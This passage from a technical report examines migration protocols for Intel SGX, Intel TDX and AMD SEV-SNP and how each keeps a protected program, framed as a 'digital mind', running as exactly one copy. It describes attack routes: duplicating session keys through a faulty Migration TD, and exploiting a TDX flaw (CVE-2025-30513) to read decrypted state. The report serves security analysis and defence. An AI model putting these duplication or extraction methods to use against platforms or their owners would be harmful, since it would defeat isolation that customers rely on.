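Later work supports the doubt but doesn't describe this exact case. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) compares migration designs by whether a move is atomic, meaning that only the destination is active if the move succeeds and only the source is active if it fails. It doesn't credit the 2018 design with this property. Paverd, one of the four researchers behind that design, also worked on CTR, in which a separate key service releases the key to only one destination. In the CTR paper, Nakatsuka and colleagues explain that changes inside an enclave cannot stop someone from restoring one saved state on several machines.

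The Migration Enclave could refuse to send the data to any other destination once it has sent it to B. That would prevent the duplicate on C, but the program would be lost if B really had broken down. Even resending the data to B would be safe only if B kept a record of having installed it that survived a restart.

### When the source loses power

The protocol has a second weak point, between deleting the source's counters and installing the data on the destination. During this time the counter values exist only in enclave memory on the source, first in the moving enclave and then in the Migration Enclave. Enclave memory doesn't survive a loss of power, and Alder and colleagues describe no step in which the Migration Enclave seals the waiting data to disk.

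If the power fails at that moment, the sealed files and the portable key are still on the disk, and the source's processor can still decrypt the key. But the counter is gone, so an enclave that requires a counter check rejects every file. A digital mind could be lost this way even though its entire state was intact on the disk.

An emergency mode that accepts the newest file without a counter would let the host start a duplicate, because the host has the same files after a successful move and could claim a power failure. The Migration Enclave could instead seal the waiting data to disk, but it would need a counter of its own to mark the data as delivered. Otherwise, the host could copy the sealed file and return it after the move had succeeded. The counter would protect against a power failure but not against a lost confirmation, because the source would not raise the counter without the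 confirmation.

### Later protocols change the last messages

Wilde and colleagues built Keyfort, a toolkit for enclaves on RISC-V, an open processor design, mainly for use in cars. Keyfort puts the migration logic in the security monitor, the trusted firmware that starts and stops enclaves. The monitor can pause or destroy an enclave whatever the operating system does, and by default it allows only one instance of each program.

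In Keyfort, once the new enclave has installed the state, the destination's monitor sends the source's monitor a command to destroy the original. The new enclave starts work only after the source has acknowledged this. If the acknowledgement is lost, neither enclave runs. The source can resend it a limited number of times and then raises an alarm so that someone can investigate. Wilde and colleagues chose this design over keeping the original until the destination reports success. With that alternative, the system could recover by itself, but lost messages might leave both enclaves active for a time. For enclaves with up to 16 KB of state, a move interrupted the service for less than 0.7 seconds.

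In *Reliable migration of WebAssembly enclaves*, Geisler and Gunn (2022) of Aalto University, where Alder's group worked, studied the last messages as a separate problem. They require that a moving enclave neither disappear nor continue in two places, even under attack. They use a fair exchange protocol, a cryptographic method for trades in which neither side should be able to take the other's item and keep its own. If the exchange fails, the original enclave resumes.

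Ngo and Gunn (2025), in *WebAssembly Migration with Fair Exchange*, propose a version that involves a trusted third party only if something disrupts the exchange. The third party then decides the outcome, so that the program "always ends up in exactly one place". In the lost-confirmation case, the source could not choose machine C until the third party had settled whether B had the program.

### SGX servers no longer have these counters

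The 2018 design depends on counters that, according to Intel, came from its Converged Security and Management Engine, a small separate computer in the chipset with its own firmware. The counters were never part of the SGX processor features, and an add-on called Platform Services made them available to enclaves.

Servers did not get this add-on. According to a reply in the forum thread *Platform Service Enclave and ME for Intel Xeon Server*, this is because Platform Services rely on hardware for personal computers, while data centres manage their servers differently. Intel also removed Platform Services from all Linux machines, including personal computers, with version 2.9 of its SGX development kit. In August 2021 it still supported the counters on Windows 10. Intel now offers SGX only on servers, so the machines that still get SGX lack the counters.

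The 2018 prototype therefore could not run unchanged on a current SGX server. Intel has also removed the older attestation scheme that the prototype used, but a newer scheme can replace it. The counters are harder to replace because deletion has to be permanent and the host must not be able to forge the replies.

Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* notes that some cloud providers use a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip in the server. The enclave has to reach this chip through the untrusted part of the application, so the host can delay or replace the messages, and the enclave would need a way to check that an answer is genuine and current. Keyfort keeps its counters in the security monitor and needs storage that the host cannot roll back, such as the replay-protected block in standard flash memory. SGX can't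 use this approach because it has no such monitor.

Confidential virtual machines have the same problem. According to *CVM-Store* (2026), which describes a storage system for them, they have no monotonic counters and need a trusted party outside the virtual machine to tell new data from old. Contacting that party for every change would be slow, so the system groups changes into batches. The host can always return the virtual machine to the last batch the outside party has recorded. In the stricter mode, further changes wait until the current batch is on disk and the outside party has recorded it, so a crash loses at most one batch. The faster mode doesn't wait, so a crash can lose two.

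Keeping the counters outside the machine would simplify the 2018 design. Alder and colleagues point out that an enclave using a service such as ROTE, which keeps counters on a group of machines, would not have to move its counters. It would still have to move the key that identifies it to the service. If a confirmation went missing, two machines could end up with that key, and the enclaves on both could read the same counter and pass the check.

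## Intel TDX: a start token that disables the source

In Alder and colleagues' SGX design, the source could send a program to a second machine after an error without knowing whether the first machine had already started it. Intel's migration protocol for trust domains (TDs), described in a draft specification released in April (Intel 2026), prevents this. After the source permits the destination to start the TD, the source can run it again only with proof that the destination has permanently abandoned the migration.

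### The parts of a move

Apart from the program itself, each of the two machines contributes three components:

- The migrated TD is the program that moves, together with its operating system. It plays no active part. Nothing tells it that it is moving, and the protocol doesn't need its cooperation.
- The TDX module, Intel's trusted software layer, encrypts the program on the source, decrypts it on the destination and keeps a record of whether the program may run.
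- The Migration TD, or MigTD, is a helper. The two MigTDs check each other's platforms and exchange the session keys.
- The host starts every step and carries all the data. Neither host is trusted.

A MigTD has the same protection as any other TD, so the host cannot read the keys that pass through it. The host can start one when a migration begins and shut it down once the keys are in place. One MigTD can serve several programs at once, as Wang notes in the slides *TDX Live Migration*. Each program can have only one MigTD, according to the interface reference for TD migration that Intel (2026) published in June.

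Whoever builds the program must decide at the start whether it may ever move. The host marks a TD as migratable when creating it, and must assign a MigTD before the module finalises the program's measurement, the hash that identifies it in attestation. The program's attestation report includes both the mark and a hash describing the MigTD, so an inspector who distrusts this migration scheme can accept only TDs without the mark. In the faulty server example, a mind in an unmarked TD could not move away from the repair, but nobody could use migration to copy it.

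On the destination, the host creates an empty TD, which Intel calls a skeleton, to receive the program. The skeleton gets its own memory encryption key. The key that protects the program's memory on the source machine never leaves it, so the two modules need separate keys for the transfer.

### How the session keys travel

The modules generate the session keys, and the MigTDs carry them. Intel's *Trust Domain Extension (TDX) Migration TD Design Guide* (2023) gives the sequence:

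1. The two MigTDs attest each other and set up an encrypted channel, typically with TLS, the protocol that also secures web traffic.
2. They check the migration policy, a set of conditions that the other platform has to meet.
3. The source's MigTD reads a "forward" key from its module and sends it through the channel. The destination's MigTD writes it into the module there.
4. A "backward" key travels the other way, from the destination's module to the source's.

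The forward key encrypts the program and authenticates everything the source sends, including the start token. The backward key authenticates the abort token, which the destination sends if the move fails. When a session starts, each module copies the two keys and uses those copies until the session ends. The modules generate new keys for every session and do not start one until the MigTD supplies a new key from the other side. A token the host recorded during an earlier attempt is therefore useless in a later one.

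Gu and colleagues sent the key last, because any enclave that had it could start the program. In TDX, the destination has the key before the first page of memory arrives. The key lets the destination's module read the program, but the module also needs a start token to run it. The MigTDs finish their work before any of this data moves and may no longer exist at the handover.

### Epochs keep old pages out

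The source first sends the program's memory in rounds while the program keeps running, as in an ordinary live migration. The host carries the encrypted pages and could try to deliver an outdated one.

The module sends memory in bundles of up to 512 pages, or 2 MB, so the first round for a program with 1 TB of memory takes about half a million bundles. The host can send them in parallel streams to use several processor cores. The bundles in each stream are numbered, and the destination accepts them only in order. These numbers don't show which version of a page is newer when the host sends the old and new versions through different streams.

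Migration epochs determine the order between streams. An epoch is a period of the transfer in which the source may send each page at most once. At the end of an epoch, the source produces an epoch token containing the total number of bundles sent so far. The destination starts the next epoch only if it has received all of those bundles, and it then rejects anything from an older epoch.

Suppose a page contains a balance of 100 coins, and the source sends it in epoch 0. The program then pays out 60 coins, and the new version of the page, with 40 coins, should follow in epoch 1. A host that wants the old balance on the destination has three options:

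- It can deliver the old page after the new one. The destination rejects the old page because epoch 0 is over.
- It can withhold the bundle containing the new page. The next token then gives a higher total than the destination has received, and the import fails.
- It can avoid asking the source's module for the new version. The module counts the pages that have changed since it last exported them, and makes no start token until the count is zero.

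The third check depends on the module detecting every change to a page. By default, the module makes a page read-only before exporting it. If the program then tries to write to the page, the processor stops the program and returns control to the host, which has to unblock the page and export it again later. A newer method leaves pages writable and relies on a "dirty" bit that the processor sets whenever a page changes.

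The start token is the last epoch token. Once it exists, the source's memory can no longer change, so the order of any remaining pages doesn't matter. The destination accepts these pages only at addresses that are still empty.

### The states on both sides

Each module keeps a state for its copy of the program, and the state determines whether that copy may run. A successful move goes through these states as follows.

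| What has just happened | Source | Destination | Which copy may run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MigTDs have exchanged the keys | RUNNABLE | UNINITIALIZED | Source |
| The transfer has begun | LIVE_EXPORT | MEMORY_IMPORT | Source |
| The host has paused the program | PAUSED_EXPORT | MEMORY_IMPORT | Neither |
| The program's general state has arrived | PAUSED_EXPORT | STATE_IMPORT | Neither |
| The source has made the start token | POST_EXPORT | STATE_IMPORT | Neither |
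| The destination has accepted the token | POST_EXPORT | POST_IMPORT | Neither |
| The destination has committed | POST_EXPORT | LIVE_IMPORT | Destination |
| The host has ended the import | POST_EXPORT, until the host deletes the copy | RUNNABLE | Destination |

In LIVE_EXPORT, the program runs normally while the host copies its memory. When the host requests a pause, the module pauses the program only after all of its virtual processors have stopped. The module then prevents the program from running and blocks any change to its memory. In PAUSED_EXPORT, the source sends what it could not send earlier, such as the contents of processor registers.

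Next, the host requests the start token. The module checks that it has exported all of this remaining state and the latest version of every page it has sent. It then creates the token and moves to POST_EXPORT. After that, the source cannot run the program on its own, even if the token never reaches the other machine.

When the destination accepts the token, it enters POST_IMPORT, where it is still not allowed to run the program. In this state, the host can transfer more memory and can still cancel the move if something goes wrong. To start the program, the host has to send the destination's module a commit command.

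If all the memory has arrived, the host can commit by ending the import directly, which takes the destination to RUNNABLE. It can also commit early, which takes the destination to LIVE_IMPORT, where the program runs while the host fetches the remaining pages from the source as they are needed. This shortens the pause but carries the same risk as ConstMig's split transfer for SGX. If the source fails, or the host deletes the source's copy too soon, the remaining pages are lost. Intel classes this as denial of service, which TDX does not prevent.

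### Three ways a failed move can end

How the source can resume depends on how far the move has got.

Until the start token exists, the host can cancel the move, and the source returns straight to RUNNABLE without needing a message from the destination. The destination may already hold nearly all of the program's memory, but it cannot run the program without the token.

After the source has made the start token, it needs an abort token to run its copy again. The host asks the destination's module to abort, and the module marks its copy as FAILED_IMPORT before the host takes the token back to the source. A failed copy cannot run again, and the host can only delete it. The source's module checks the token with the backward key and then allows its copy to run. One sentence in Intel's April draft describes the aborted copy as able to run, but this looks like a mistake, because the state table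 and the detailed rules both rule it out.

Once the destination commits, its module no longer makes abort tokens. If an error then occurs during the import, the destination keeps the program and moves to RUNNABLE. The source can't resume the program, whatever has happened to the destination.

Commitment is a separate step because accepting the start token would otherwise be final. If the destination runs out of memory just after accepting it, the host can still abort and return the program to the source. A lost confirmation also has a different outcome than in the SGX design. If the destination commits and the host drops the message reporting success, the source stays frozen without needing to determine what the message contained.

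### Why two copies never run

Intel's stated aim is that "either the destination or source TD, but not both, may execute" after a migration, including a failed one. The rules above are enough for a short proof that the source and destination can never both run the program, under four assumptions:

- **A1.** Both machines have genuine TDX modules that follow these rules.
- **A2.** The host cannot set a module's record of the program's state back to an earlier value.
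- **A3.** The host cannot forge a token, because only the modules and the MigTDs know the session keys.
- **A4.** The session keys connect the source to exactly one destination TD, and nobody uses them for another TD, then or later.

The proof goes through the possible events in order:

1. The destination may run the program only after committing, and it can commit only after accepting a valid start token.
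2. By A3 and A4, that token came from the source in the same session. The source makes it only when the program is paused, and then enters POST_EXPORT, where the program may not run. The source has therefore stopped before the destination can start.
3. The source can run the program again only after receiving a valid abort token. By A3 and A4, only this destination could have made it.
4. The destination can make an abort token only if it has not committed. Doing so leaves its copy in FAILED_IMPORT, from which it can never commit.
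5. If the destination commits, no abort token exists and none can be made later, so the source stays stopped. If the destination aborts, it never runs the program. Either way, at most one copy runs.

If the host cancels before the source has made a start token, the destination keeps waiting for one. A later attempt uses new keys, so its start token does not work on the abandoned copy.

The argument holds for any number of moves because each begins with one copy that may run and ends with at most one, and the destination of one move can be the source of the next. A program can also return to a machine it has left, because it arrives as a new TD with new keys and the frozen copy from its earlier stay does not block it. TDX therefore avoids the problem that a permanent stop flag caused for SGX enclaves.

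The proof does not depend on the network or the host's honesty. In the digital mind example, the operator can drop tokens, cut cables and stage failures at every step, and will still have at most one running mind. The operator may well end up with none, since the proof sets only an upper limit. For example, the program may be lost if the destination fails after receiving the start token.

### One key sent to two destinations

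A4 is the weakest of the four assumptions. Suppose the source's MigTD sends the same forward key to machines B and C.

1. The MigTDs on B and C each write the key into a skeleton TD.
2. The source exports the program once, and the host delivers a copy of every bundle to both machines.
3. The source makes one start token, and the host copies that too.
4. B and C both find the token valid, and both commit.

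The mind now runs on both B and C, although all three TDX modules followed their rules. The modules cannot detect the duplicate because a bundle's header does not identify the destination. In Intel's June reference, the header contains the bundle's size and type, the protocol version, the stream and epoch numbers, some counters and an authentication code. A start token adds only the total number of bundles.

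The operator could also keep the original. If the source holds B's backward key, B can abort and send back a valid abort token. The source then resumes while C commits and starts the same program.

The April draft warns that a MigTD must never send one key to more than one peer, because somebody could then migrate the same TD to several destinations. To make this rule easy to follow, the source's module generates a new key every time the MigTD reads one, and the old key stops being valid for the next session. A MigTD that reads a new key for each peer is therefore safe. But the MigTD holds the key in its own memory, and the module can't control what the MigTD sends through its encrypted channel, so only the MigTD's own code keeps one key from reaching two destinations. The design guide describes the same sequence.

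The warning concerns the sender, but the receiving MigTD must work just as correctly. One MigTD can serve several TDs, so a faulty MigTD could write the same forward key into two skeletons on its machine. Intel describes no check by the module that would catch this.

The rule also has no time limit. If a MigTD kept the forward key after a move, the operator could replay a recording of the transfer into a new skeleton months later and start the mind as it was on the day it moved. That would amount to a snapshot, which Intel's protocol does not support. A module loses its session keys when the host deletes the TD or when new keys replace them, but neither event erases a copy inside a MigTD.

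How much of the guarantee comes from hardware is easier to see with the layers side by side.

| Layer | What it contributes to a move | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor hardware | Keeps the host out of the memory of the module, the MigTDs and the program | Intel |
| TDX module (firmware) | Generates keys and tokens, checks epochs, and decides which copy may run | Intel, which can update it while TDs keep running |
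| MigTD (replaceable software) | Chooses acceptable destinations and gives each key to only one of them | Any vendor |
| Host | Carries the data and starts each step | The operator, untrusted |

The module's code, rather than the processor's circuits, enforces the rule that only one side may run. Ensuring that there is only one other side is the job of a program that the operator could write itself. TDX has a stronger handover than the SGX designs, but the guarantee still depends on ordinary software that somebody has to audit.

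### What an inspector would have to check

The operator can't hide its choice of MigTD, because attestation covers it. An inspector could read the source code of one MigTD, approve it, and reject any mind bound to a different one. Intel provides a reference version that could serve as a starting point. Three features of the design complicate this check.

First, the hash in the report need not cover the MigTD's code. When the host binds a MigTD to a program, it can set flags that leave parts of the MigTD's description out of the hash. Intel's June reference lists 17 of these flags, including one for the measurement of the code. An operator may have a legitimate reason to leave out this measurement, such as installing a corrected MigTD without changing the hash. But when it is left out, an inspector who compares only hashes could approve a MigTD with any code. The reference also defines a record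 of the flags, so the inspector can check which ones the host set.

When the program moves, it gets a new MigTD, and the destination's module recalculates the hash to describe it. Intel doesn't require anyone to attest the program again after a move, reasoning that the original report already covers the first MigTD and its policy. This works only if that policy admits no unsuitable MigTDs and the MigTDs it does admit have equally strict policies. Intel therefore describes the program's trusted computing base as including the whole pool of machines it may move between. A single unsuitable MigTD anywhere in that pool could produce a duplicate.

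The inspector could detect an unapproved MigTD, but not a duplicate, by asking for a new report after every move. The copies on B and C would both produce genuine reports, and an operator could show the inspector either one.

The policy mostly specifies which machines are acceptable. It can require a minimum version of the TDX module, certain platform features or particular MigTDs on the other side. TDX enforces no policy of its own and leaves the contents to the MigTD's author. Even if the policy is strict about destinations, the code that applies it could send the key to two of them, so the inspector has to read both the policy and the code.

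The other assumptions have weak points too. A1 and A2 depend on the hardware that protects the module and on the module's code, in which security reviewers have found flaws. The circuit board that De Meulemeester and colleagues built can make a protected machine read stale data, the kind of failure A2 rules out. A1 would fail if the operator could forge an attestation report, because an honest MigTD might then hand the forward key to an impostor. A3 looks safer against an attacker without such equipment, because each token has a 128-bit authentication code, which is too long to guess.

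### Intel's alternative to the Migration TD

*Intel TDX Module Extension for Pre-Migration* (Intel, draft of November 2025) proposes replacing the MigTD with an extension of the TDX module. The extensions on the two machines attest each other, check the policy and exchange the forward and backward keys. The migration then continues as before.

The extension uses a policy that belongs to the program, whereas a MigTD carries its own. The host sets a hash of the program's policy before the module finalises the program's measurement, and nobody can change the hash afterwards. At the start of each migration, the host supplies the full policy and the module checks it against the hash. The hash is part of the attestation report, so an inspector can see which policy will apply to every future move.

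For a one-copy rule, the main advantage is that the operator could no longer supply the code that handles the keys. Intel would supply it with the module, so the inspector would have one supplier to trust instead of a pool of MigTDs from different vendors. The inspector would still have to trust the extension, which Intel counts as part of the trusted computing base of every TD that can migrate. The draft deliberately leaves out the extension's internal details. The job of sending each key to only one destination would move from replaceable software to firmware, which outsiders would find harder to check.

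A fixed policy is also a drawback for a program meant to last, because the operator cannot relax the conditions later. A mind whose policy named only today's platforms would have nowhere to run once the last of them wore out. The MigTD design is more flexible, and Intel's June reference includes functions for assigning a new MigTD to an existing program.

The same reference mentions a "Migration Setup Service" with a policy hash that the module records when it finalises the program. This appears to be the November design under a new name.

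### Devices have to be released before the pause

A digital mind would probably do much of its computing on accelerators such as GPUs. An extension called TDX Connect lets a device read and write a TD's protected memory directly, once the TD has checked the device. This creates a problem for migration, because the device could keep changing that memory after the processors have stopped.

The host therefore has to detach every such device before it pauses the program. The module will not pause a TD that still has a device attached or a device's memory mapped into its own. Intel's protocol moves the TD's memory and processor state, but not what is stored inside a device. A mind with part of its state in a GPU's memory would have to copy that part back into the TD first, and would need a suitable GPU on the destination to continue. The protocol never notifies the program of the move, but a program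 that loses its accelerators is likely to notice.

If a program uses TDX Connect, the source must also send all of the program's memory before the module makes the start token, so the host cannot start the program early and fetch the rest later. The rule is stricter for these programs because a device may fail if a page is missing. It can make the pause longer, but it avoids the period when the program's memory is split between two machines.

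### What is available in 2026

TDX migration is a feature of Intel's module, and the host can check whether the module has it. Intel had not released all of it by April 2026. Intel's draft from that month still listed the newer way of tracking changed pages, which leaves them writable, as a preview. TDX Connect, which supports directly attached devices, works only with the newer method, so a program set up for such devices could not yet migrate at all. Other programs could use the default method.

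Intel's June reference covers both methods but carries the usual disclaimer that it does not commit Intel to any feature. The November design for replacing the MigTD is also a draft and does not announce a product.

Even with support in the module, a cloud customer can use migration only if the provider also has a hypervisor that can carry out the steps, a MigTD and a pool of compatible machines. Every possible destination has to support the processor features that the host gave the TD when it was built. The specifications describe what a provider could offer but don't name any cloud service that offers it. Customers can check the attestation report to see whether their TD is marked as migratable. A TD without that mark cannot move by this protocol, even if the provider adds support later.

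## What security reviews found in TDX migration

The proof that TDX never runs two copies of a program assumes that the TDX module's code correctly implements the module's rules. Researchers from Google and Microsoft have examined that code in three reviews, with Intel's help. None of the vulnerabilities in the two reviews that covered migration allowed a violation of the rules for start and abort tokens, but some still let a host reach a program's state.

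The first review, Google Project Zero's *Technical Report into Intel TDX* (2023), covers version 1.0 of the module, which did not support migration. The reviewers found ten vulnerabilities, which Intel fixed before releasing products with TDX. Intel added migration in version 1.5, which both later reviews examined.

### Microsoft's review: forged reports

*Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes four months of work on TDX 1.5, ending with two weeks when researchers from both companies worked at one site. They examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities, four of them in live migration.

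The first finding was a design flaw. A program's attestation report describes its MigTD, but the data behind the report moves with the program, and only the MigTD protected that data during the move. A host with a malicious MigTD could alter the data in transit so that the report for its own program described someone else's. The forged report could even state that the program could not be migrated, so customers who refused migration could still be tricked into sending secrets to an impostor.

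The second flaw was more useful for making copies. A feature let the host reattach a MigTD to a program that the MigTD had served before, and the module recognised the MigTD by an identifier that the host could forge. The host could therefore replace the approved MigTD of a program that had already passed attestation, then read everything the program exported. The third flaw hid the replacement, because the program's report still contained the old MigTD's hash.

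Intel fixed all three problems in version 1.5.05. After a move, the report now always contains the hash of the MigTD that the destination host attached. Intel also removed the reattachment feature, but its June 2026 reference includes functions for assigning a new MigTD, which are worth a new review.

The fourth flaw was missing checks on incoming data. One number in the migration data should be between 0 and 3, but the module accepted larger values and used them to look up its own records, which could corrupt its memory. Intel added the checks.

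### Google's second review

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) examines TDX 1.5. Google's team worked with Intel's security researchers for five months in 2025, according to *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026). The review concentrated on live migration and on partitioning, which lets a customer run several virtual machines inside one TD.

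Version 1.5 has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. Of these, 8,034 define the TD's metadata, the processor features exposed to it and the tables of states that migration requires. All of this code is in the trusted computing base of every TD on the machine, including those that never migrate.

The reviewers read the code one function at a time. They also used two static analysis tools, which look for errors without running the program, but these found little. For this review, Google's team had a machine that could run TDX, which it had lacked in 2023. The team built a toolkit that puts TDs into chosen states and tries attacks on the production version of the module.

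The reviewers also gave the code to Gemini, Google's language model. It was most useful for finding places where the processor runs ahead of a safety check and may read memory that the check should protect. Gemini examined 97 functions in about five hours and produced around 200 reports, almost half of them duplicates. The reviewers spent three days reducing these to 16 credible cases. Intel had already fixed nine, two could not work on real processors, and five were new. Gemini was less reliable on other kinds of error, where its wrong reports often looked plausible and took a long time to check.

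The review found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements. Each vulnerability has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

| Flaw | Severity (out of 10) | Type | Part of the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | 7.9 | Value changed after the check | Import of a migrating TD |
| CVE-2025-32007 | 4.4 | Read past the end of a buffer | Import of migration metadata |
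| CVE-2025-27940 | 4.1 | Processor runs ahead of a check | Attaching a helper such as a MigTD |
| CVE-2025-27572 | 4.1 | Processor runs ahead of a check | A TD's access to special registers |
| CVE-2025-32467 | 4.1 | Processor runs ahead of a check | Releasing memory keys and virtual processors |

The first flaw let a host take over a TD completely. The other four could leak the module's own memory. With CVE-2025-32007, for example, a host could use its own TD and MigTD to read up to 8 KB of the module's working data, so being unable to migrate did not protect other TDs on the machine. Swidowski and colleagues recommend a switch that turns migration off for a whole machine and shows up in attestation.

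A host working with a dishonest MigTD could also make the module shut down by leaving required entries out of the incoming data. Intel confirmed the bug and planned to fix it in a later release, but did not class it as a vulnerability because TDX does not guarantee availability. The digital mind could still lose its unsaved state in such a shutdown.

Some defences held, including the one against a host that exports the same page of memory several times. If equal contents always gave equal encrypted data, the host could see when the page changed and perhaps work out a secret from that. The module prevents this by mixing a counter into the encryption. The host would have to increment the counter 2^64 times to make it repeat. Each call to the module adds at most 512 to the counter and takes about 10,000 processor cycles, so at 5 billion cycles a second the attack would take roughly 2,285 years.

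### How one flaw got around the tokens

CVE-2025-30513 is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which software checks a value but uses it after someone has changed it. Here the value was a set of TD attributes that includes a debug flag. Developers can create a TD with this flag set so that the host can read its memory during debugging. The TDX module refuses to import a migrating TD with the flag set, because the host could read its secrets. The flaw allowed a host to set the flag after the module had checked that it was not set.

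The host could then read the program's decrypted state. SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise* quotes Google's researchers as saying that the host could "construct another TD with the decrypted state". Because the host decides when to migrate, it could wait until the program had passed attestation and received its secrets. The host also did not need a second machine, because one machine can act as both source and destination.

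In the digital mind example, the operator could begin a move, read the mind's state as it arrived, and cancel before the source made a start token. The source would then return to RUNNABLE, as Intel's protocol prescribes. The modules would correctly record one runnable mind, but the operator would also have a readable copy. The operator could adapt that copy to run in an ordinary virtual machine, where no TDX module controls the number of instances.

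Two of the four assumptions behind the proof fail in this attack. The module does not follow its own rules (A1), and the host obtains a session key that only the modules and MigTDs should have (A3). The attack also shows that the proof does not cover a copy outside TDX, because the tokens only control which TD may run. Moving a program without leaving a copy therefore also requires that its state never leave the sealed hardware in readable form.

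Attestation would partly protect a payment program in the same position. An ordinary virtual machine can't produce a genuine TDX report, so a bank that asked for a new one would reject the copy. Stolen passwords and connection keys might still let the copy pass as the original elsewhere. A copied mind wouldn't get the same protection, because the operator can put it to work without proving its identity to anyone.

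Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state, START_IMPORT, which records that an import is under way. The attack worked only on TDs marked as migratable. Swidowski and colleagues report that Google had never enabled live migration in its production cloud, so none of its customers were exposed.

### The Migration TD still lacks a public review

Google's team did not review the MigTD because it was not considered ready. Microsoft's review covered the module and the software that loads it, but not the MigTD's code. No public review of that code appears to have followed.

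This is the most important gap in the reviews for a rule against copies, because only the MigTD's code keeps one session key from reaching two destinations. Intel wrote its reference MigTD in Rust, which prevents most of the memory errors possible in C, the language used for the module. But Rust would not stop a MigTD from sending one key to two destinations, because that is a logic error. A good review of Intel's version would also help only an inspector who required that version.

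If Intel replaces the MigTD with the module extension it drafted in November 2025, the extension will need a review of its own.

### Fixes and version numbers

Intel published the five flaws on 10 February 2026 in advisory INTEL-SA-01397, along with a sixth that its own staff had found (Intel, 2026). It had already sent corrected modules to customers between September and December 2025. In August 2026, Intel announced three more flaws in another advisory, and these also affect the corrected versions (Intel, 2026).

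| Processor | Affected by the February flaws | First version Intel lists as fixed | Affected by the August flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th and 5th generation Xeon | 1.5.20 and earlier | 1.5.24 | 1.5.28 and earlier |
| Xeon 6 with E-cores | 1.5.20 and earlier | 1.5.25 | Not listed |
| Xeon 6 with P-cores | 2.0.12 and earlier | 2.0.14 | 2.0.16 and earlier |

Intel's August advisory does not mention migration. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, the wider group of TDX flaws that Intel announced the same day might allow a host to bypass attestation checks or decrypt a guest's memory. Google had already updated its own servers.

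An inspector needs to know that the operator has installed a security fix. Every trusted component therefore has a security version number, which appears in the attestation report. When Intel fixes a serious flaw, it raises the number and publishes new reference data, so that anyone who checks a report from an older version can see that it is out of date. Intel calls this process TCB (trusted computing base) recovery.

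According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the new data became available on 10 February 2026, but only to those who ask for early updates. Everyone else gets it on 10 February 2027. Until then, an inspector who uses the default setting can receive an "up to date" verdict for a machine that still has CVE-2025-30513. The delay gives cloud companies time to test the new module and customers time to change their rules. An inspector who does not trust the operator should ask for the early data.

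Migration policies need the same attention. A policy can require a minimum version on the destination, but the newest production release had the flaw when Google's team examined it. A minimum set at that time would have allowed migration to a vulnerable machine, and would keep allowing it until somebody raised the minimum.

A program also isn't notified when an update or a move to another machine changes the trusted software beneath it. Swidowski and colleagues call this a critical gap, because the program has no signal for when to request a new report. The inspector would have to request reports regularly and could still miss a short period on a vulnerable machine.

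Some hosts can replace the module while TDs keep running. Others must restart, which ends every TD on them, so a mind running there would have to move first. If the migration feature on its current machine has a flaw like CVE-2025-30513, the operator can attack during that move or start another migration on the same machine.

### A patch cannot recall a copy

All these measures protect only state that is still sealed. If an operator extracted a mind in 2025, the new module, a higher version number and a fresh attestation report have no effect on the copy. A bank can replace leaked keys and make the stolen ones useless, but a mind's memories and character can't be replaced in this way, and the copy can run for as long as somebody has hardware for it.

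The extraction might also remain secret. Google's reviewers found no evidence that anyone had used the five flaws against Google's customers. That is reassuring if customers trust Google to look, but in the digital mind example, the company under suspicion also holds the logs.

Valamehr, who works in Intel's security research group, argues that no product is absolutely secure and that a product becomes stronger as more people examine it. Intel had patched all five flaws by the time the findings appeared, and it is considering how to use Google's AI methods in its own checks. The record partly supports him, since the reviews removed real ways to extract a program and Intel's own staff found the August flaws. But both reviews of version 1.5 found serious errors in the code that imports a migrating program, and new features keep adding code to the module.

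The benefit of better reviews also looks different for a mind whose program has to stay sealed for decades. Suppose the operator has a 2% chance each year of finding and using a flaw before Intel fixes it. The chance of at least one extraction in 30 years is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. If better reviews halved the yearly risk to 1%, this would fall to about 26%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Halving the risk would be a large improvement for most customers, but the mind would still have roughly a one in four chance of ending up with a copy nobody could recall.

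## AMD SEV-SNP: a migration agent decides

AMD's confidential virtual machines can also move. In an ordinary move, AMD's firmware stops the source and gives a helper virtual machine, called a migration agent, everything needed to restart the program. The agent then determines how many copies start, which is the most important part of the move, but AMD leaves the agent's software for someone else to write.

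### Migration in the original SEV

The first version of SEV, from 2016, had its own migration commands. The Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* describes how KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, uses them. The host begins with a "send start" command that includes the destination's certificates. Further commands encrypt the guest (AMD's usual term for the protected virtual machine) one region of memory at a time, and a "send finish" command deletes the encryption context. Matching "receive" commands rebuild the guest on the destination, and the last one makes it ready to run.

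The host can cancel the move at any time before it issues "send finish", and later try another destination. The documentation doesn't mention any message that the destination must receive from the source before its last command. A dishonest host could apparently send the whole guest, cancel the move on the source, and finish it on the destination, which would leave two runnable copies.

That gap fitted the threat model of the time. AMD assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024, *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*). SEV-SNP, introduced in 2020, dropped that assumption and moved the job of checking the destination from the source's firmware to the migration agent.

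### How a guest gets its agent

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes the migration agent as an ordinary SEV-SNP virtual machine with a special role. One agent can serve many guests, but each guest has at most one agent at a time. The host binds a guest to its agent when it launches the guest.

The guest's owner decides whether to allow a migration agent. Every guest has a policy that nobody can change after launch, and bit 18 permits or forbids an agent. The policy moves with the guest, and the destination's firmware continues to enforce it.

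The firmware records the binding as a report ID, a random number that identifies one running instance of a virtual machine. If the host starts a second copy of the agent, that copy has a different ID and cannot export the guest. This is stricter than SGX, where all instances of a program have the same identity.

During the launch, the agent also gives the guest a root key, from which the guest can derive sealing keys. The root key moves with the guest, so the guest can still read its sealed files on the next machine. Alder and colleagues' portable key did the same for SGX enclaves. The agent knows the root key, so it could also derive the sealing keys.

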